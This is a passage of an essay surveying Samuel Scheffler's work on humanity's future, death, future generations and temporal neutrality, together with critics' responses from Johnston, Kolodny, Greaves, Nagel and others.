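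Johnston mainly objects to the ranking. He argues that something can be necessary for everything we care about without mattering more than those things do. Otherwise the Big Bang would matter more to us than our children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection, with oxygen as the example. He answered that humanity's future, unlike oxygen, also matters to us in its own right, and that we would see its loss as a reason why other things mattered less, not just as a cause of our losing interest. This answer distinguishes humanity's future from the Big Bang, but it doesn't establish the claim Johnston disputes, that humanity's future matters more than one's children.

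He and Altshuler also doubt that the comparison is fair. People have always known that they and their friends will die, and have planned their lives accordingly, but they don't think of humanity as having a familiar lifespan. Altshuler says the proper counterpart to the asteroid would be immortal people suddenly becoming mortal. One of them who had set out to record the death of every star would presumably be devastated. Our own projects are already adapted to mortality, so it is no surprise that mortality doesn't undermine them.

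Johnston tries to construct a fairer test. Everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have lived out their normal lives. This test is still not quite fair, because the strangers vastly outnumber your friends, and a little benevolence towards each stranger could decide the matter. When Johnston evens the numbers by making the people you care about half of humanity, he doesn't know what he would choose. His criticism seems to succeed. Scheffler gives good grounds for thinking that we are more vulnerable to humanity's end than we realise, but "matters more" suggests a preference, and his scenarios don't test for one.

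### How long must humanity last?

Humanity will certainly end someday, and hardly anyone minds. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's death. People apparently need humanity to last for a long time after them, but not forever. Scheffler isn't sure that they have a reason for this distinction, and suspects that they can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

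Wolf used the example against Scheffler, suggesting that if a distant end to human life gives Alvy no reason to stop doing his homework, a nearer one may not either. Lerner reports that Scheffler wrote in reply, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem".

Johnston argues that Scheffler's view could imply that no human life has ever been worthwhile. Scheffler says that we need humanity to have a future if the idea that things matter is to keep a secure place in our thinking. But a future of Mafia families fighting across the galaxy would be no comfort, so presumably the future has to contain worthwhile lives. The last generation has nobody after it, so its lives aren't worthwhile. That leaves the generation before it with no worthwhile lives to follow, so its lives aren't worthwhile either, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a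 fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and so always needs new investors. He concludes that much of what is good in life, such as music, conversation and raising children, is good now whatever happens later.

The regress works only if having no worthwhile successors makes a life worthless. If it only makes a life worse, the last generation's lives would still contain some value, and the generation before would have something to look forward to. Most of what Scheffler says fits this milder view, since he claims that many things would matter less and that others would matter just as much. But his remark about the very idea that things matter goes further, and his position would be easier to defend without it.

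### Why we need to die

The third lecture is about one's own death. In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler says that it is reasonable to fear death, contrary to what the ancient philosophers Epicurus and Lucretius taught. Yet he also thinks that living forever would undermine our confidence in our values. Williams had argued that an immortal life would become tedious, whereas Scheffler argues that what we now value has its value for us only within a life that ends.

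He gives three reasons. We understand a life as having stages, such as childhood and old age, and judge success and failure partly by what suits each stage. Many of our values, such as courage and health, make sense only for creatures who can come to serious harm. And we have to decide what is worth doing because we have so little time. A woman with forty working years must choose between medicine and the violin, but an immortal could postpone either for a thousand years and still have time for it.

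Kolodny replied to each of these. He argued that an endless life could have endlessly many stages, and that immortals could still suffer injury and loss. He also argued that time isn't the only thing that can be scarce, since a chance to make up with a friend may come only once, and an immortal who missed it might regret it forever. He then asked how it can be reasonable to fear ceasing to exist if never ceasing to exist would be no better. Even if it makes no sense to want to live forever, he argued, one can keep wanting to live a little longer.

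Kolodny thought the arguments show at most that immortals wouldn't have human values. Scheffler later took a similar view, telling Marshall that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to immortal beings. People who wish to live forever usually want their present lives to go on, and he thinks this wish is confused because those lives are shaped throughout by the fact that they will end. This view is easier to defend than the claim that nothing would matter to immortals. It also explains why he sees no conflict between needing to die ourselves and needing other people to live on.

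### Who "we" are

Scheffler concedes at the start of the lectures that guesses about how people would react to such scenarios are "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify". He also limits what he means by "we". He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's "wait-and-see" use of the word, in which a speaker makes a broad claim and waits to see how much of it he can keep. But he is more cautious than Lewis and says from the outset that he is describing his own attitudes and those of people who share them. He is concerned mainly with people who, like him, don't believe in a personal afterlife. Those who do might be less disturbed by the end of humanity, though he thinks even they would lose interest in curing cancer.

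Peter Stone (2014), in his review of *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks these concessions leave very little. Nobody has ever lived in a world without a human future, so he sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it, including his own. He finds the conclusions that don't depend on such intuitions banal, since "only a lunatic or a philosopher" would deny that people care about more than their immediate experiences. Lerner notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research, but suggests that his real subject may be how people sitting comfortably at home imagine they would react. This fits Scheffler's remark to Marshall that the scenarios hold up "an evaluative mirror" to us. This reading would also make the conjecture easier to check, since one could ask people. But Johnston warns that people tend to imagine themselves in a good light, and what they imagine is no guide to whether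 the despair would last, which is what Wolf and Scheffler disagree about.

Cottingham called the book "about as good as analytic philosophy gets" in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. His one misgiving was that Scheffler and all his critics discussed the end of humanity through recent novels and films and ignored religion. Much biblical teaching calls for compassion and help for those in distress, even though it assumes that the end may come at any time. Communities that really expected the end soon may be the nearest thing to the evidence that Stone says is missing. But many of them also expected to survive it, so they are not among the people Scheffler means by "we".

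## The 2015 Uehiro Lectures and the 2025 book on leading a life

Wolf had asked whether people would be right to despair if humanity were about to end, and Scheffler had answered that he was still working on the argument. He presented it as the 2015 Uehiro Lectures, an annual public series on practical ethics at Oxford. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2015 Lectures* page lists the three lectures as "Temporal Parochialism and Its Discontents", "Reasons to Worry" and "Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations". Oxford University Press published the resulting book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, in 2018.

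Scheffler thinks modern liberal societies are parochial about time. Their members argue fiercely about climate change but have few developed ideas about why it matters that humanity continues or what they hope later generations will achieve.

### Beneficence and its limits

Philosophers writing about future generations often ask what we owe them and answer in terms of beneficence, the promotion of others' well-being. On this view, a girl born in 2150 and a stranger alive today should matter to us for the same reason, because their lives can go well or badly. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) accepts this reason but thinks some of the strongest reasons to care are different. He asks more broadly why the fate of future generations matters to us at all. A man who thinks about his parents only in terms of what he owes them leaves out most of why they matter to him, and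 Scheffler believes philosophers have left out something similar about future generations.

Scheffler complains that an approach based on beneficence makes concern for the future look like a matter of duty, with only sympathy to motivate it. The approach also seems to need a population axiology, a theory that ranks possible worlds by how good they are even when different numbers of people live in them. Philosophers haven't agreed on one. They dispute, for example, whether an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. In his third lecture, Scheffler said that even if they did agree on one, he didn't see how it would motivate anyone.

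He also thinks beneficence misdescribes what we want. In his view, we want the chain of generations that produced us to continue and our successors to live in conditions that let them flourish, not just a large amount of well-being at some time or other.

### Love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

Scheffler thinks many people love humanity and, as with anything they love, are distressed by the thought of harm to it. Crocker (2021) notes in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* that Scheffler approvingly quotes Jonathan Bennett, who admitted to a strong but "unprincipled" preference for humanity to have a long future and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped. This helps answer Wolf and Frankfurt's objection about egoism, since people who love humanity have an unselfish reason to want it to survive.

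Scheffler returned to this theme in May 2025 in "Existential Catastrophe and the Love of Humanity", a lecture at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). He responded to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord uses the term to mean extinction or another event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

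The reasons of interest come straight from the Tanner Lectures, where Scheffler argues that we have an interest in humanity's survival because the value of much that we do depends on it. One of his examples is making bridges safer in earthquakes. In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) highlight his claim that taking part in projects that will outlast us has a further benefit, helping us think more imaginatively about what human societies could become.

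Reasons of valuation come from everything else that would disappear with humanity. Scheffler's list includes beautiful singing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. In 2012 he had observed that people who value something normally want it to last. He now uses this as a premise, and concludes that "the future of humanity is the future of value". For example, a woman who loves fado has a reason to want there to be singers in 2200, even if she has no view about posterity.

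Future people depend on us, and Scheffler argued in the Tanner Lectures that we also depend on them. He now adds that this mutual dependence gives us a reason to do something for them in return, and that anyone who responds to ordinary reciprocity should respond to this too. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see how this could be a non-moral reason, as Scheffler says it is, since people who return favours may do so partly because they think they ought to. The comparison with ordinary reciprocity also seems strained, because an engineer protects people in 2080 from falling bridges, while all they do for her is exist, which they don't choose to do.

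Scheffler admits that it isn't always clear how the four kinds of reason fit together. Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is the foundation, because people would have less interest in humanity's survival if they didn't already care about it.

### Conservatism about value

All four kinds of reason depend on attachments people already have, and so, Scheffler says, on a conservative disposition to preserve what they value. He doesn't mean political conservatism, but an idea he takes from G. A. Cohen, his opponent over Rawls, who thought we have some reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Suppose we can either gain something worth 5 without losing anything, or gain something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5 that we already have. The total rises by 5 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Cohen thought everyone sane has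 at least some bias against the second option.

Scheffler explains the bias through his account of valuing. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and people can't be attached in this way to something that has never existed. Parents, for example, can't love children they haven't yet conceived as they love the ones they have. So everyone who values anything favours some existing things over merely possible ones. Scheffler finds it hard to see this as irrational, because he can't see what the alternative would be.

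Preserving a thing means getting it into the future, which often takes change and imagination. Scheffler points out that museum conservators, for example, have active work to do. Someone who values coral reefs or her city's old harbour has reason to want a climate that they can survive, and that requires changes to power stations. She doesn't need a population axiology to have this reason, though the case from beneficence may need one, because climate policies will affect how many people ever live.

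But attachments can also provide reasons on the other side. A mining town may value its pits and the life around them, and Scheffler's disposition gives the townspeople a reason to preserve those too. He says stronger reasons can outweigh such a reason, and presumably they do here, but conservatism by itself doesn't determine which attachment should give way.

### Greaves's review

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a 2019 review for the journal *Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defends the broadly utilitarian account that Scheffler finds inadequate. She thinks that biotechnology and unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose values aren't the ones we want it to have) are arguably much greater extinction threats than climate change. On what she calls a fairly conservative estimate, 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity doesn't die out early. An extra one in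 ten million chance of imminent extinction therefore means losing, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹ lives. She considers this roughly as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century.

Greaves thinks that, with so much at stake, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect future people because believing in them makes one's own life feel more worthwhile. Scheffler rejects this reading of the reasons of interest, saying that we have an interest in humanity's survival partly because future people already matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing. They reduce to the reasons of love and valuation if they rest on future people mattering to us, and they belong to the utilitarian account if they rest on future people simply mattering. She seems right, and her point also weakens the reasons of reciprocity, which she regards as an add-on to those of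 interest.

She also thinks Scheffler overstates how much he differs from utilitarians, who can talk about reasons without talking about duties and needn't regard sympathy as the only moral motive.

Her other main objection is that he describes what people care about instead of saying why they should care about it. Someone who asks why she should worry about future generations is told that she loves humanity, and may then ask why she should love humanity. This objection seems less damaging. On Scheffler's account, Ruth's friendship with Daniel gives her real reasons to help him if the friendship is worth valuing, and she needn't first show that Daniel matters from the point of view of the universe. Scheffler can say the same about loving humanity. But a stranger who feels nothing for Daniel isn't making a mistake, and it seems that a man who lives for his racehorses and doesn't care what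 happens after his death isn't making one either.

### People without the attachments

Scheffler still has a reply to the man with the racehorses, because he recognises weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment and doesn't reject beneficence. Meijers and Wolters think these weaker reasons commit him to ranking worlds where humanity flourishes above worlds where it doesn't, which would bring him closer to the population theorists than he admits.

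They also suggest an argument from justice. Suppose the man's contemporaries can't lead worthwhile lives unless humanity has a future, and justice requires protecting their chance to lead such lives. Then he may owe it to them not to endanger that future, whatever he feels about it. This argument looks promising, and it relies only on the 2012 claim about how much our lives depend on humanity's survival, not on the reasons of love or reciprocity.

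Michael Cholbi, writing about the Tanner Lectures, argued that the hope for humanity to continue probably doesn't require Scheffler's outlook, and that people who reject his conservatism have equally strong reasons for that hope. Scheffler's conclusion would then apply to more people, but conservatism would be less important than he thinks.

### People in the far future

Crocker imagines aliens kidnapping the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raising their descendants with no knowledge of human culture. He thinks interest, valuation and reciprocity would then give us no reason to care how those descendants fared, leaving only beneficence and perhaps love. He also imagines aliens stranded on earth who learn our culture from the last humans and carry it on, which he thinks would make the last humans regret their extinction less. If AI carried it on instead, he thinks almost everything would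 depend on whether AI could be conscious. He concludes that Scheffler's reasons have more to do with culture than with human generations.

People in the year 12,000 may share as little of our culture as Crocker's captives do. Scheffler could reply that a continuous chain of upbringing and teaching would still connect them to us, and that we value, among other things, humanity's habit of inventing new ways to live. So we can want the chain to reach them without knowing what they will be like. But wanting this is different from caring how each of them fares. Suppose a store of nuclear waste will leak in ten thousand years unless we seal it properly, and the leak will poison a few thousand people without endangering anyone else. Our present attachments seem to give us little reason to seal it, while beneficence gives us an obvious one.

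Meijers and Wolters make a similar point about global poverty. People in rich countries surely have some non-moral reasons to want to end it, but these are trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. They think the main virtues of Scheffler's reasons may be that they motivate people and avoid the puzzles of population ethics. Their criticism seems fair where individuals would suffer, but his reasons may count for more in a painless extinction, where it is controversial whether people who never exist lose anything. Meijers and Wolters also complain that he barely engages with earlier work, such as David Heyd's *Genethics* (1992).

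### The book of 2025

*One Life to Lead* (2025) begins with the question of what it is to lead a human life. Scheffler answers that it involves living through time and forming attachments to particular people and projects, and that the two are closely connected. He believes that our sense of lasting through time goes together with a sense of belonging to a chain of generations. He thinks modern people have largely lost the idea of a partnership with their ancestors and descendants, in which each generation hands down knowledge and values to the next.

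Unlike his two previous books, this one doesn't seem to have grown out of a lecture series. Several chapters take up the subjects of separate papers and talks. The chapter on temporal neutrality follows an essay in a 2021 volume on Parfit, and he had also discussed attitudes to time in the last Uehiro lecture. The chapter on ageing follows a 2017 paper. The chapter "Attachment, Partiality, and Deference" resembles *Partiality, Deference, and Engagement*, a talk he gave to the Aristotelian Society in London in June 2022, when he was calling the book *The Lives We Lead*.

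### Two hours of pain

Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or bad event in a life does not in itself affect how much it should matter. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) points out that Rawls and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who disagreed about much else, both thought rationality required it. Sidgwick also thought it was common sense, but Scheffler says he was almost certainly wrong about that and cites Parfit's work as evidence.

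Most people would rather have suffered two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow, even though that means more pain. In an example of Parfit's, a patient wakes up in hospital unsure whether he has already had his operation. The surgeon needs his cooperation and so can't use an anaesthetic, but a drug afterwards makes patients forget the pain. The patient will probably hope the operation is over, even if that means it was a long one. Thomas Nagel, who had supervised Scheffler's dissertation, reviewed *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books in February 2026. He says Parfit thought this bias towards the future irrational and believed it would be better to look back on past pleasures with as much satisfaction as we look forward to future ones.

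Scheffler answers that the future is part of our "deliberative landscape", since we can affect it but not the past. The prospect of pain makes us try to prevent it or, failing that, prepare for it. Once it is over, relief is a suitable way to recognise how bad it was. Parfit had noted a difficulty for this kind of defence, since people care about future pain even when they know it is inevitable. The need to prepare partly explains this, but it hardly explains why a patient who can do nothing useful in either case should still hope so strongly that the pain is behind him.

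Scheffler argues that rationality doesn't generally require neutrality, and that people who thoroughly adopted it would find it harder to form and keep the relationships they most value. For example, a husband who was as distressed the evening after his wife's operation as the evening before couldn't share her relief. Scheffler doesn't claim that rationality requires the bias, or even that he can show it to be rationally defensible. He thinks it is so much a part of human life that we couldn't remove it without damaging much that we care about. This is a good reason to leave it alone, though someone could agree that the bias is useful and still think it is a mistake.

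M. G. F. Martin agrees with Scheffler's conclusion but not with how he reaches it. In *All in good time* (2026), a commentary in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, Martin discusses Scheffler's conditional acceptance of a revised form of one of Parfit's arguments. He suggests that we have more fundamental reasons to reject neutrality than those our relationships give us. If so, even someone with no close relationships would have reason to reject it.

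The economist Tyler Cowen is more sympathetic to neutrality. In Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality*, he finds some of Scheffler's examples compelling, such as the author who will write six good books in her life and cares how many are still to come. But he asks what discount rate (the percentage by which a good counts for less with each year of delay) Scheffler would use in such cases. This seems to miss the point, because Scheffler denies that we have any single attitude to time that one number could capture. Cowen also suggests that neutrality should govern judgements about social welfare even if it doesn't govern personal ones, and this is harder to dismiss. A government doesn't have a life to lead, but it still needs some way to choose between flood defences that save a hundred people in 2030 and others that save two hundred in 2090.

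### Why grief subsides

People usually grieve less as time passes, and we think this is appropriate. But the reason for grief is that someone has died, and that person is still dead ten years later. Why isn't it disloyal to stop grieving?

According to Nagel, Scheffler answers that grief is both a painful feeling and a disruption of the usual forward-looking stance towards life. It turns all the mourner's attention to the past. But her reasons to go on with her work and friendships never expired, and they "gradually prevail", so she doesn't need to discover a new reason to stop grieving. Other emotions follow different courses, and there is no comparable reason for gratitude to fade. Scheffler also discussed grief in the Philosophy Bites podcast episode *Samuel Scheffler on Grief and Time* (2025).

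This better explains why a widow returns to her life than why she should feel less sad, since she could teach her classes every day and still feel the loss as sharply as before. But it does help with the worry about disloyalty, especially alongside Scheffler's earlier work on ageing. In *Aging as a Normative Phenomenon*, Scheffler (2017) argued that a relationship can still give the survivor reasons after the other person has died. The widow might finish her husband's garden or keep a promise to him long after the worst of her grief has passed, so grief isn't her only way of being loyal. As people age, more of their relationships have ended this way, and in the new book Scheffler considers the "normative poverty" this loss can bring.

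### Living in the present

Scheffler thinks we face a problem he calls "temporal dissonance". We always live in the present, yet at almost any moment most of our lives lie in the past or the future, and he is puzzled by how we can think of ourselves in both ways at once. Nagel admits that the problem doesn't grip him. He says Scheffler's own account of emotions shows that the present isn't very confining, since people who feel remorse or hope now are already connected to other parts of their lives. But he agrees with Scheffler's solution, which is to live each moment both in the present and as part of an extended life.

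In a letter the magazine printed in March, Ed Jesudason, of NHS Lothian and Queen Margaret University in Edinburgh, questioned how much of a human life depends on that extension. He pointed out that a cardiac arrest can cause memory loss so severe that people lose their connection to their own past and future. They may still enjoy good relationships with the people who care for them. This doesn't refute Scheffler, who is describing what it is to lead a life and could say that such people have lost part of it. But it suggests that the goods of attachment can survive the loss of much of the rest.

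Nagel is most enthusiastic about Scheffler's treatment of those attachments. Scheffler argues that people want not only to satisfy their own desires but also to meet demands they didn't invent, such as the needs of a friend or the difficulty of the violin. Part of being a friend is deferring to the other person's own view of what she needs, even when one disagrees.

Scheffler holds that these demands are part of morality, within limits set by justice and fairness. Nagel would have liked more on the impartiality that sets those limits. For example, a mother who could get her son a job by calling an old colleague would want to know whether the call is part of being a good parent or unfair to the other applicants.
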